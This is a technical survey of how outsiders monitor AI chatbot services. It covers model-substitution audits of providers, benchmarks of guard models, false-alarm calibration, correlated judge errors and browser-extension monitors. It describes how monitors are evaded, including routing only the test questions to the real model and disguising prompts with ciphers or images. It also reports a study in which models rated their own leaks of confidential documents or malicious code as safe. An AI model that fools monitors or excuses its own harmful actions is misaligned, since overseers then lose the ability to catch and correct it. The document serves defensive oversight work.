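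If people donate their conversations through the vendor's export tool, the vendor can remove the tool or change what it includes. A browser extension can make its own record instead. Donors can edit a file before they send it, so researchers need to check alarming conversations. They can send the same prompts to the service from a test account, although the reply may well differ.

Donated conversations are therefore more useful for discovering unexpected kinds of failure than for measuring how common those failures are. Researchers can also take realistic prompts from them for use in test accounts, which makes a test more relevant and harder for the vendor to recognise.

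### The same name, a different model

All these results are about a service at the time it was tested. "ChatGPT" is the name of a product, and OpenAI decides which model answers. Even when the model's name stays the same, a vendor can update the model, change its hidden instructions or adjust a filter.

Test results can differ greatly between model versions. Slides from a CCDH talk, published by the EU programme Better Internet for Kids (2026), compare GPT-5 with GPT-4 on prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. CCDH found harmful content in 53% of GPT-5's replies and 43% of GPT-4's. (This appears to be a separate test from *Fake Friend*, which also reports 53%.) GPT-5 invited the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its replies, compared with 9% for GPT-4. According to Better Internet for Kids' notes on the talk, CCDH also plans to test ChatGPT 6.

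In that case the new model had a new name, so CCDH knew when to test again. An unannounced update gives testers no such warning. This is a particular problem for long studies, because the service can change before they end. *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) describes a four-month test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI by researchers at Stanford and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that focuses on young people and technology. They concluded that teenagers should not use chatbots for mental health advice or emotional support. That conclusion seems robust because it rests on tests of four products, but any percentage from a four-month test could be an average over several versions.

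Repeating the safety test is the most direct way to find out whether its result still holds. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 53%, a tester needs about 390 independent replies from each version, and someone has to classify them all. Outsiders have therefore looked for easier ways to tell whether a service is still running the same model.

### Comparing two sets of replies

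The usual method is a two-sample test. An auditor collects one set of replies from a trusted reference and another from the service, then calculates a distance between them. Two sets from the same model will differ a little, because chatbots generate text partly at random. The auditor therefore sets a threshold that an identical service would exceed by chance only, say, 5% of the time. If the distance is above the threshold, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the service matches the reference.

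For example, an auditor might ask the reference model and the service 50 times each to schedule a meeting, offering two calendar tools that do the same job. Suppose the reference picks the first tool 40 times and the service picks it 25 times. The proportions for the two tools are 0.8 and 0.2 for the reference, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the service. Squaring the two differences and adding them gives a distance of 0.18.

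The auditor then splits all 100 choices at random into two groups of 50 and recalculates the distance. After a thousand such shuffles, fewer than 1% of the distances will be as large as 0.18, so chance is a poor explanation for the original distance. A smaller distance would not have proved that the models were identical, since 50 replies might be too few to reveal the difference.

The rank-based uniformity test, or RUT, applies this logic to ordinary text. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed it for companies that serve open-weight models, which an auditor can also run at home. It works as follows:

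1. The auditor sends the service 100 ordinary prompts, taken from WildChat, and keeps one reply to each.
2. The auditor's own copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times.
3. The auditor scores every reply by how predictable it is to the local copy. At each token (a word or part of a word), the model ranks every token that could come next. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appeared, so a reply made entirely of first choices scores zero.
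4. For each prompt, the auditor works out what share of the local replies scored lower than the service's reply, breaking ties at random.
5. The auditor tests whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model, its reply is just one more draw from the same source, and it is as likely to rank near the bottom as near the top. A different model will tend to produce replies that bunch together somewhere in the ranking. RUT measures the bunching with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

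ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

Here n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest share. With four prompts, shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are spread almost evenly and give a value of about 0.02. Shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues simulated dishonest providers that sent anything from none to all of their requests to a different model, and averaged RUT's detection rate over that range. Random alarms at a 5% rate would score 0.05. RUT scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the provider added hidden instructions meant to disable the model's safety training. It scored lower on quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely. For three models cut to 4 bits per parameter, RUT scored between 0.39 and 0.64. At 8 bits, it scored 0.05 on two of the three, no better than random alarms.

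The researchers also tested four commercial endpoints, which are addresses where a company serves a particular model. RUT found clear differences at two, both serving the same small Llama model. An older test, which compares replies character by character, rejected a third endpoint in every trial, but only because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

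### Honest services that look different

That missing space shows how easily an auditor could wrongly accuse an honest company. Companies can serve the same model with different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. They may also add a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) measured how system prompts affect tests of a model's identity. It gave each of five unchanged models three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", and about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. Because the models were unchanged, every alarm was false, at least about the model's identity. RUT raised 8 false alarms in 15 tests, and the older character-based test raised 10. Even the single space made the older test reject three of the five models.

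For safety monitoring, though, an outsider may want to detect a new system prompt. A company could keep the same model but instruct it to stop warning users about dangerous diets. If RUT then raised an alarm, it would be a false alarm in a test for model swaps but a correct one in a test for changes in the service's behavior. Anyone using these tests has to decide which kind of change they want to detect.

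Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to catch a company that replaces only a small share of the replies, without flagging legitimate variation. They reason that a setting such as temperature makes all the replies slightly more or less probable under the claimed model, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that stand out.

The auditor runs each reply through a local copy of the model and calculates a z-score, which is how many standard deviations more surprising the text is than the average for text the model generates itself. The auditor then chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's z-scores closest to zero, and counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the limit on this count, the auditor runs the model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that 95% of honest audits do not exceed for each configuration,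 and uses the highest. In the main tests, this limit was between 5 and 8 replies in 200.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints they considered honest, and the highest false-alarm rate at any of them was 6.9%. They judged the endpoints honest from the companies' documentation and a short test of the settings, so they could not be certain that all 26 were. The next table shows how often API-TAIL, using 200 requests, detected a company that replaced 10% of the replies from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model.

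| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside company | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Model from another family | 100% | 100% |

The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations the researchers tried. The 0% detection rate is a serious weakness, because it never rose above 7% when they replaced more of the replies or doubled the number of requests. When the researchers recalibrated RUT to tolerate the same range of honest settings, it detected none of the main substitutions at the 10% level, although RUT is a rival method and they were testing their own adaptation of it.

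### Tests that need only the replies

RUT and API-TAIL score the text using the model's own predictions, so both require a copy of its parameters. AgentProv and KBF need only replies, so they can also compare closed models.

AgentProv records which tool a model chooses, as in the calendar example. It presents 20 situations, each with several tools that do the same job, and repeats each situation 50 times. The auditor shuffles the order of the tools and keeps their descriptions similar in length, so that the choice reflects the model's own habits. An audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar at typical prices.

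Wang and colleagues compared 36 open-weight models with one another, and AgentProv told all 630 pairs apart. When they compared each model with itself, AgentProv raised no false alarms and RUT raised two. In the 15 tests with system prompts, AgentProv raised one false alarm and RUT raised eight. With so few tests, AgentProv's true false-alarm rate in this setting could still be up to about 30%. Because AgentProv tolerates system prompts, it would probably also miss new instructions that made a chatbot less safe.

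Knowledge Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF) tests a service with questions about obscure numerical facts. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that models agree about well-known facts and answer inconsistently about very obscure ones. Between these are questions that one model keeps answering the same way and other models often answer differently. The answer might be three years off on the opening date of a minor railway station, for example, but it is still useful because the auditor checks only whether the service gives the same answer as the reference.

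The auditor first asks the reference model to suggest such facts, then keeps the questions about them that the model answers consistently under different settings. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this left 224 questions. When the researchers asked them again, the model contradicted its earlier answers about three times (1.3%). Three contradictions are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so KBF assumes the true rate could be as high as the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, about 4.4%. At the 5% level, KBF would then flag a reseller claiming to offer Sonnet only if it found about 16 or more mismatches in the 224 answers.

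KBF detected all 155 substitutions the researchers considered financially worthwhile, across 16 commercial endpoints. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself, or in another 28 comparisons with newer models. If those 44 tests were independent, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. Changing the system prompt, the temperature and other settings produced no false alarms in another 30 tests.

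Both methods are weaker against a company that substitutes another model only part of the time. AgentProv no longer detected GPT-5.4-mini being served as GPT-5.4 once the real model handled 40% of requests. KBF caught 95% of cases only once the company sent between 15% and 55% of requests to the substitute, depending on the models. A company that recognised the test questions could also send just those to the real model. To keep companies from preparing for the tests, Fang and colleagues recommend generating new questions, and Wang and colleagues keep some test situations private.

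### Resellers and original vendors

Many customers buy access to a model from a reseller instead of the company that made it. A dishonest reseller can charge for an expensive model, send the requests to a cheap one and keep the difference. Wang and colleagues cite a study of resellers in which 11 of 24 endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. In one case, the reseller advertised GPT-5 but supplied GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

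Fang and colleagues used KBF to test 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms and flagged seven, six of which were advertised as Claude models. On one platform, 47.9% of the answers from the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 did not match the official ones, compared with 4.3% when the official service repeated the test. Two of the other flags were close to the threshold. On seven platforms that sold Opus at two prices, KBF flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. That pattern suggests cost-cutting, but a flag shows only that the answers differ, and Fang and colleagues say that establishing the cause would take separate evidence.

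Some resellers are honest. Wang and colleagues used AgentProv to compare nine OpenAI models bought through OpenRouter, a large intermediary, with the same models bought from OpenAI, and found no difference in any of them.

An auditor can create the reference for an open-weight model without anyone's permission by downloading the published parameters. For a closed model, genuine replies come only from the vendor's official service. Comparing a reseller's replies with those genuine replies can expose the reseller, but this method cannot test the vendor, because comparing the vendor's service with itself on the same day shows nothing.

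| Service under test | Reference | What a difference means |
|---|---|---|
| Any company serving an open-weight model | The auditor's own copy | The service does not behave like the published model under the expected settings |
| A reseller of a closed model | The vendor's official service | The reseller's service differs from the vendor's |
| The vendor of a closed model | Replies saved from the vendor earlier | The vendor's service has changed |

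In the last row, the auditor can show that something changed but not which model is running now or whether the vendor's description was accurate in the first place. If, from the first day, the vendor had used a cheaper model than it claimed, the saved replies would come from that model. Every later test would then find no difference, and an honest reseller's replies would match the saved ones too.

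The original vendor also has more freedom than a reseller to change what it supplies. A reseller that sells "Claude Opus 4.6" and supplies something else has misled its customers. Anthropic or OpenAI can usually improve a product without breaking a promise, unless it has said a named version will stay fixed. An undisclosed change may therefore be legitimate and still make last month's safety results out of date.

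### Watching a vendor for changes

To detect changes in a closed service, an auditor has to save replies before the changes happen. KBF and AgentProv suit this because the auditor can store answers or tool choices and compare them with later ones. KBF is cheap enough to run every week. Excluding the cost of preparing the questions, an audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

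An auditor who tests an unchanged service every week, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To reduce that chance, the auditor can save two separate sets of replies at the start and, after an alarm, run a second test that compares new replies with the second set. If an alarm counts only when the second test also raises one, the chance of a false alarm over the year falls to about 12%.

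It is less clear how many real changes such a test would catch. Wang and colleagues found that AgentProv could tell nine OpenAI models apart in all 36 pairings, so it would probably detect the change if OpenAI replaced one of them with another. An unannounced update is likely to be a smaller change. Perhaps the nearest equivalent is the previous release of the same model, which was the hardest for API-TAIL to distinguish. Loosening only a safety filter might leave the model's tool choices and its memory of obscure facts unchanged.

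An organisation like CCDH could use a weekly change test to decide when to repeat its full set of prompts, which would save most of the work of coding responses. It would still need to repeat the full set every few months, even if the test never detected a change. It would also need to send a few of the original safety prompts each week, since those are the most likely to reveal a change in the filters.

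## Running the analysis locally, without a cloud service

A monitor that records an AI service all day produces far more text than anyone wants to read, so it needs software to pick out the replies and actions that look harmful. The easiest way is to send each exchange to a large commercial model for checking, as AEGIS's optional threat assessment does. In a local setup, the software that checks the exchanges runs on the user's own hardware.

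### What a remote judge costs the monitor

The company that provides a remote model can close the monitor's account or restrict how the model may be used. Such restrictions already limit what outsiders know about commercial judges. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guard models but left out commercial services such as OpenAI's moderation tool, because their terms restrict adversarial testing.

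The company can also change the judge model. If a monitor flags 2% of a chatbot's replies in May and 4% in June, the chatbot may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. An operator who cannot keep the old judge has no good way to tell which.

Using a remote judge also reveals to its provider what the monitor is investigating. A researcher who uses an OpenAI model to assess tests of ChatGPT sends OpenAI the test prompts, which the company could use to recognise later tests.

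Finally, the judge's provider receives the user's private data, often including the passages the user would least like to share. Promises not to store data may not help much. Anthropic's zero-data-retention terms, for example, make an exception for flagged sessions, and a safety monitor sends a lot of text that looks like a policy violation.

### What local operation costs

Local models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones because they have to fit in the memory of the user's computer. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter, or about 4 GB if the user compresses it to 4 bits per parameter. A model with 0.6 billion parameters needs about 1.2 GB uncompressed, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

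Secure Agentics' *Adrian*, an open-source monitor for AI agents, can be installed fully offline. It uses a version of Google's Gemma 4 that takes up 3 to 5 GB to evaluate an agent's actions and reasoning. Secure Agentics lists an Nvidia graphics card as a requirement and warns that an ordinary processor will be slow. It also offers a managed dashboard that needs much less setup, so many users may end up using the cloud version.

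A cloud provider can update its judge for every customer within hours of discovering a new kind of attack, while a local user has to notice and install the new version. A local monitor also has no data from other users, so if a chatbot gives the same dangerous answer to 500 people, each person's monitor records one odd reply. Users can share new rules or alarm counts without sharing their conversations, but somebody has to organise this.

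### Fixed rules

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that 8 grams of paracetamol a day is safe, when the usual adult limit is 4 grams. A fixed rule could flag any reply that mentions a daily dose above 4 grams. This kind of rule can check text, system calls or network destinations, and it returns each match with the rule's name, so the user knows what triggered the alert.

The rule would miss a reply that recommended sixteen 500 mg tablets, which is the same dose. It would also flag a reply warning that 8 grams can destroy the liver. Rules work best when the target has one exact form, such as a canary or a forbidden folder.

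Rules take almost no computing power to run. llm-fw, a local proxy that is free for noncommercial use, uses them mainly to look for prompt injection, which is text planted to make a model ignore its instructions. Its maker says the rules take less than a millisecond. llm-fw first decodes text hidden in common encodings such as Base64. Text hidden this way can get past much larger models.

### Similarity search

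A similarity search compares new text with a library of known harmful examples. A small model called an embedding model first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The monitor then calculates the cosine similarity of two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of the arrow that list a represents. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but as a short example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

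The output is a score and the closest known example. A monitor with the dangerous paracetamol reply in its library would probably catch the version about sixteen tablets, perhaps even in another language. llm-fw uses an embedding model of about 120 MB that covers 100 languages. Its maker says a comparison takes less than 20 milliseconds once the model has loaded.

Similarity search misses harms that resemble nothing in the library. It can also match opposite claims, such as "8 grams is safe" and "8 grams is never safe", because they share a subject. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which describes a defence that partly relies on retrieving known attacks, reports false alarms on 1.6% of harmless prompts and attributes most of them to overcautious matching.

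### Small classifiers

A small classifier needs no graphics card and learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. It typically takes in a text's word counts, weighted towards words that are rare in other texts, and returns a probability that the text is harmful.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small classifiers with larger neural models at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The comparison used 43,523 prompts from nine public collections. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, the best small classifier came within one percentage point of a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters. When the researchers scrambled the spelling and inserted invisible characters, the small classifier beat the larger model by more than 26 points.

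The small classifiers missed more than 70% of the attacks in five collections they had not been trained on, and labelled 72% of the attacks harmless with high confidence. This undermines a popular way to save money, in which a small classifier handles the easy cases and passes the doubtful ones to a bigger model. Majhi and colleagues built such a system, and it caught only about 40% of attacks in the unfamiliar collections because most of the others never reached the bigger model.

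Small neural classifiers may generalise better. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one with 0.3 billion parameters that, by its makers' own figures, scored within 1.7 points of the best guard model on harmful prompts. All these results concern familiar categories of harmful text, so an organisation with unusual concerns would have to label its own examples.

### Open-weight guard models

A guard model takes a prompt, a reply or both, often with a list of forbidden categories. It returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and sometimes a category and an explanation. Because it is a language model, it is much more likely to distinguish a warning about paracetamol from a recommendation to take it.

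Guard models can still miss harmful text for simple reasons. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text-only guards blocked none of 100 harmful requests sent as images, because the images never reached them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, found that all 18 guards they tested did badly on prompts disguised with simple ciphers and on the replies to them. A monitor that first decodes text with fixed rules would avoid some of these failures.

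Some guard models don't always give a verdict. In Young's tests, two models answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, one in 11% of its responses and the other in 14%. A monitor should treat a missing verdict as a fault, never as "safe".

The explanations that guards give for their verdicts are also of limited use. Wu and colleagues tested whether three families of guards could identify the words that justified their verdicts, and the best scored below 15% on a measure of overlap with the correct passage. The user therefore needs the full exchange to check an alarm.

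### Test results for small guards

Wu and colleagues, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, tested guards of 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and 5,000 replies. Young used 1,445 English prompts. The table shows both studies' false-alarm rates for guards of up to 8 billion parameters.

| Guard model | Test | Harmful text caught | Harmless text flagged |
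|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | Wu and colleagues, prompts | 90.4% | 9.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Wu and colleagues, replies | 89.4% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Young, prompts | 82.0% | up to 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | Young, prompts | 78.0% | up to 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | Young, prompts | 77.1% | up to 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Young, prompts | 57.6% | up to 35.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Young, prompts | 44.9% | up to 5.7% |
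| Llama Guard 3 8B | Young, prompts | 21.8% | up to 2.7% |

Young's error rates on harmless text are upper limits because he seems to have counted unreadable verdicts as errors. Some of the sample counts in his paper also do not add up, so small differences between his rows mean little.

For most of the other guards, Wu and colleagues give only F1 scores in figures. F1 combines precision (P), the share of alarms that are correct, with recall (R), the share of harmful items caught:

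F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On replies, which matter most to someone monitoring a vendor, YuFeng-XGuard scored 86.1% with 8 billion parameters and 81.7% with 0.6 billion. Qwen3Guard scored 83.6% and 81.5% at the same sizes. A laptop user therefore loses little accuracy by choosing the smaller version of either model, though PolyGuard's smallest version scored about 15 points below its largest.

Two guards with similar F1 scores can have very different false-alarm rates. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) report in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* that their guard came within one F1 point of the strongest open one while flagging fewer than half as many harmless prompts. They are chip designers with a product to promote, but the gap shows why a buyer should ask for both the F1 score and the false-alarm rate.

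False-alarm rates also depend on which harmless text the testers choose. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its own guards flagged between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless queries from real traffic, and that two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged more. Llama Guard tends to raise fewer alarms. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.8%), and *GuardrailAgent* reports a rate of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. However, Llama Guard 4 scored only 0.540 out of 1 on attacks collected from the internet, compared with 0.875 for GuardrailAgent's own system.

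The catch rates may be lower on new kinds of text. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts that Young took from public collections but only 33.8% of the 145 he wrote for the study. The guard's developers may have trained it on the public prompts or very similar ones. But Young's own prompts were also more ambiguous. In one, someone claiming to be a supplier asked, "What's the process for accessing your vendor database?", which a sensible person might allow. The drop is probably real, but its size partly reflects his choice of prompts.

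Both studies ran the guards on data-centre graphics cards. Compressing a guard to fit on a laptop could change its verdicts, so the user should test the compressed version.

### Nine correct alarms and a thousand false ones

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 will be correct.

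In general, if b is the share of exchanges that are harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are correct = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

For half the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or 9 false alarms in 100,000 exchanges. Every guard in the table has a much higher rate. PolyGuard-8B would raise about 9,100 false alarms along with its 9 correct ones, and its F1 score would fall from 91% in the benchmark to about 0.2%. The guard would still be just as good at telling harmful text from harmless text, but its score would fall because only 0.01% of the exchanges here are harmful, compared with 57% of the benchmark's prompts.

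Llama Guard 4's false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 100 false alarms. If it caught about half the harmful exchanges, about 1 alarm in 20 would be correct. That is much better for the person checking the alarms, but five harmful exchanges would go undetected.

The number of alarms is more manageable for one person. At a 1% false-alarm rate, someone who has 50 exchanges a day would get a false alarm every two days and a harmful exchange about every 200 days. That is tolerable if checking an alarm takes a minute, but many people would stop checking after three months of only false alarms.

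Some faults are much more common than this. Grok Build uploaded repositories so often that even a mediocre detector's alarms would have been mostly correct. The problem is worst for rare harms that a monitor has to recognise from their meaning.

### Setting the threshold

Most classifiers and many guards can produce a score as well as a label, so the user can set the level of suspicion that raises an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed harms. The user can choose a threshold based on how many false alarms they are willing to check. Someone with 50 exchanges a day who will check one false alarm a week can accept a false alarm rate of about 0.3%.

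The user then needs a threshold that produces this rate. The simplest method is to score a set of harmless exchanges and count how many each possible threshold would wrongly flag. However, a threshold chosen because it did well on one sample will tend to do slightly worse on new exchanges.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, correct for this with a method called conformal risk control. In their set-up a low score means danger, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below the threshold. If n is the number of harmless examples and k the number that a threshold wrongly flags, they choose the highest threshold for which:

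(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 999 harmless examples and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most 9 of them. The extra 1 counts the next exchange as a possible false alarm.

The method keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average across all the samples a user might have collected, but a particular user's rate could be higher. With 999 examples, the true rate would be between roughly 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but it usually needs more examples and catches less.

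Very low rates are also hard to achieve under this formula. With a limit of 0.009%, (0 + 1) / (n + 1) is small enough only if n is at least about 11,000. The person with 50 exchanges a day would have to label more than seven months of harmless exchanges, and the threshold would have to flag none of them.

Whether the limit on false alarms applies to each message or each conversation affects how many harmless conversations are flagged. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, each independently, it will flag about 26% of harmless 30-message conversations. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this by counting a whole conversation as one example.

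Calibration limits false alarms, but it does not make a poor detector better at distinguishing harmful outputs from harmless ones. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, reports that with a false-alarm limit of 20%, the monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs on one dataset, using a small model trained for that dataset, but only 32% on another, where it used Llama Guard. At that limit, the example above would also produce about 20,000 false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites related work in which a detector that ranked cases well did not necessarily give useful early alarms at low false-alarm rates. Monitors are therefore best judged by their catch rate at the false-alarm rate the user intends to set.

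Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the generating model's own confidence in each word as a free alternative to a separate judge. On maths problems, with a false-alarm rate of about 30%, a separate judge caught more than 90% of wrong answers and the model's own confidence caught about half. For a closed model, the vendor would also have to provide the confidence scores, so the separate judge is both more independent and more accurate here.

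The guarantee holds only if new exchanges resemble the examples. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested thresholds for judging an agent's tool calls. A fixed threshold exceeded its limit as the detector became noisier, while regular recalibration kept the rate stable. With tools absent from the examples, a standard conformal threshold stayed within its limit in only 12 of 24 conditions. A user should therefore recalibrate the threshold after a major change to the chatbot, the guard or the kind of work they do.

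### Who trained the guard

A guard model that runs offline can still depend on an AI vendor's definition of harmful content. Meta publishes Llama Guard, Google publishes ShieldGemma and Alibaba publishes Qwen3Guard. These companies cannot switch off a downloaded copy, but each chose its model's harm categories and training examples.

ShieldGemma checks for four kinds of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. An agent that uploads a private repository might break none of these rules. Vendors design guards mainly to stop their customers' chatbots from producing offensive or dangerous text, so this gap need not mean that a vendor is hiding anything. But a monitor of vendors needs a different list of harms.

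Some guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, judge text against a policy that the user supplies, so an organisation like CCDH could use its own definition of a harmful reply. This makes the analysis much less dependent on OpenAI's definitions, but the model can still misunderstand a policy. Wu and colleagues found that gpt-oss-safeguard sometimes mistook a general overview of investment products for harmful financial advice.

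Guards from universities and nonprofits often start from a vendor's model too. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the nonprofit Ai2 made PolyGuard by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Ai2 built WildGuard on a model from Mistral, a French AI company. Adrian's default judge is a Google model, so someone monitoring an agent that runs on Google's Gemini would be using one Google model to judge another.

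### Errors that models share

Using two guards from different companies seems an obvious remedy. How much it helps depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose each misses a share p of harmful exchanges, and c is the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. Then:

joint miss = p² + c·p(1 − p)

If two guards each miss a share p of harmful exchanges, both would miss p² of them by chance, and any shared misses beyond that are extra overlap. For example, if each guard misses 10% and the misses are unrelated, both miss only 1%, or 10 out of 1,000 harmful exchanges. With a correlation of 0.5, the second guard still helps, but both miss 5.5%, or 55 out of 1,000.

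The same formula applies to false alarms. In the earlier example, requiring a second guard with a 1% false-alarm rate to confirm each alarm would cut the false alarms from 1,000 to about 10 if the two guards' mistakes were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, about 505 would remain.

Studies of general language models suggest that the correlation between guards' misses is well above zero. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) also found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a basic design. Replacing two mediocre guards with two better ones may therefore reduce the number of cases both miss by less than their separate scores suggest.

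Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models. The equivalent number of independent judges is given by a standard formula, k / (1 + (k − 1)c), where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation. For this panel it is 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The items were not about safety, so the correlation between guards may be higher or lower. If it were also 0.391, two guards that each miss 10% of cases would both miss about 4.5%.

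*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt or the training run did not eliminate the shared errors. This weakens the advice to choose a guard from a different company, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that doing so is still better than choosing two models from the same company.

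Shared errors could also have distorted some of the benchmark results. Wu and colleagues labeled most of their test by majority vote of three large models, one of which was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus. PolyGuard, YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard, which scored well, were all built from earlier Qwen models. If a guard made the same mistake as the models that set the labels, the test would have counted its answer as correct. People reviewed some of the labels, and Qwen models may simply be a good basis for a guard, so it is hard to say how much shared errors affected the scores.

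### Models that judge their own work

A model may also rate its own output too highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this with answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the models were probably responding to something in the text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other studies in which judges favoured answers from their own model family.

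The evidence is mixed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and that many earlier studies did not separate this explanation from bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety test, found no strong evidence that its judges were more lenient toward models from their own families.

A stronger effect appears when an agent reviews what it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same actions in different settings. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction if the code appeared in the model's own earlier turn. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

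Where an action appeared in the conversation affected the model's ratings more than a statement about who had written it. When a model rated its own code in a new conversation, it told working code from broken code almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing would score 0.5. When it rated the code in the same reply that produced it, the score fell to 0.89. A separate monitor that sends each action to its judge in a new conversation should therefore avoid most of this bias, even if the agent and judge are the same model. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which sells agents that review their own code, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

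Combining different methods may reduce shared errors more than combining different brands of guard model. On familiar prompts, Majhi and colleagues found only a 23% overlap between the errors of a word-count classifier and those of a small neural model. A rule that checks outgoing traffic for a canary should share even fewer errors with a guard model, because it doesn't interpret the text.

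## Browser monitors and how to check the monitor itself

Most people use chatbots through a web page, so the easiest monitor for them to install is a browser extension, an add-on that can read and change the pages they visit. It needs no proxy and usually no administrator rights. But an extension that can read every conversation can also copy it, and in 2025 researchers found popular extensions doing this.

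### How an extension reads a chatbot

A browser holds each page in memory as a tree of elements, such as buttons and paragraphs, called the document object model (DOM). When someone opens ChatGPT, the browser runs the extension's script alongside the page and notifies it whenever the text changes. A reply usually arrives a few words at a time, so the script waits until the text stops growing and then passes it to a set of rules or a small model. If the reply looks harmful, the script adds a warning beside it, though the user may have read most of the reply by then.

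An extension can also intercept the messages that pass between the page and the vendor's server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Sound Alarm Over “Prompt Poaching” Browser Extensions* describes extensions that abuse both this method and reading the page. Interception gives the exact text before the page displays it, and sometimes the name of the model. Reading the page gives a better record of what the user saw. A page redesign or a new message format can break either method, and neither covers the vendor's phone app.

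### Three monitors and what their makers claim

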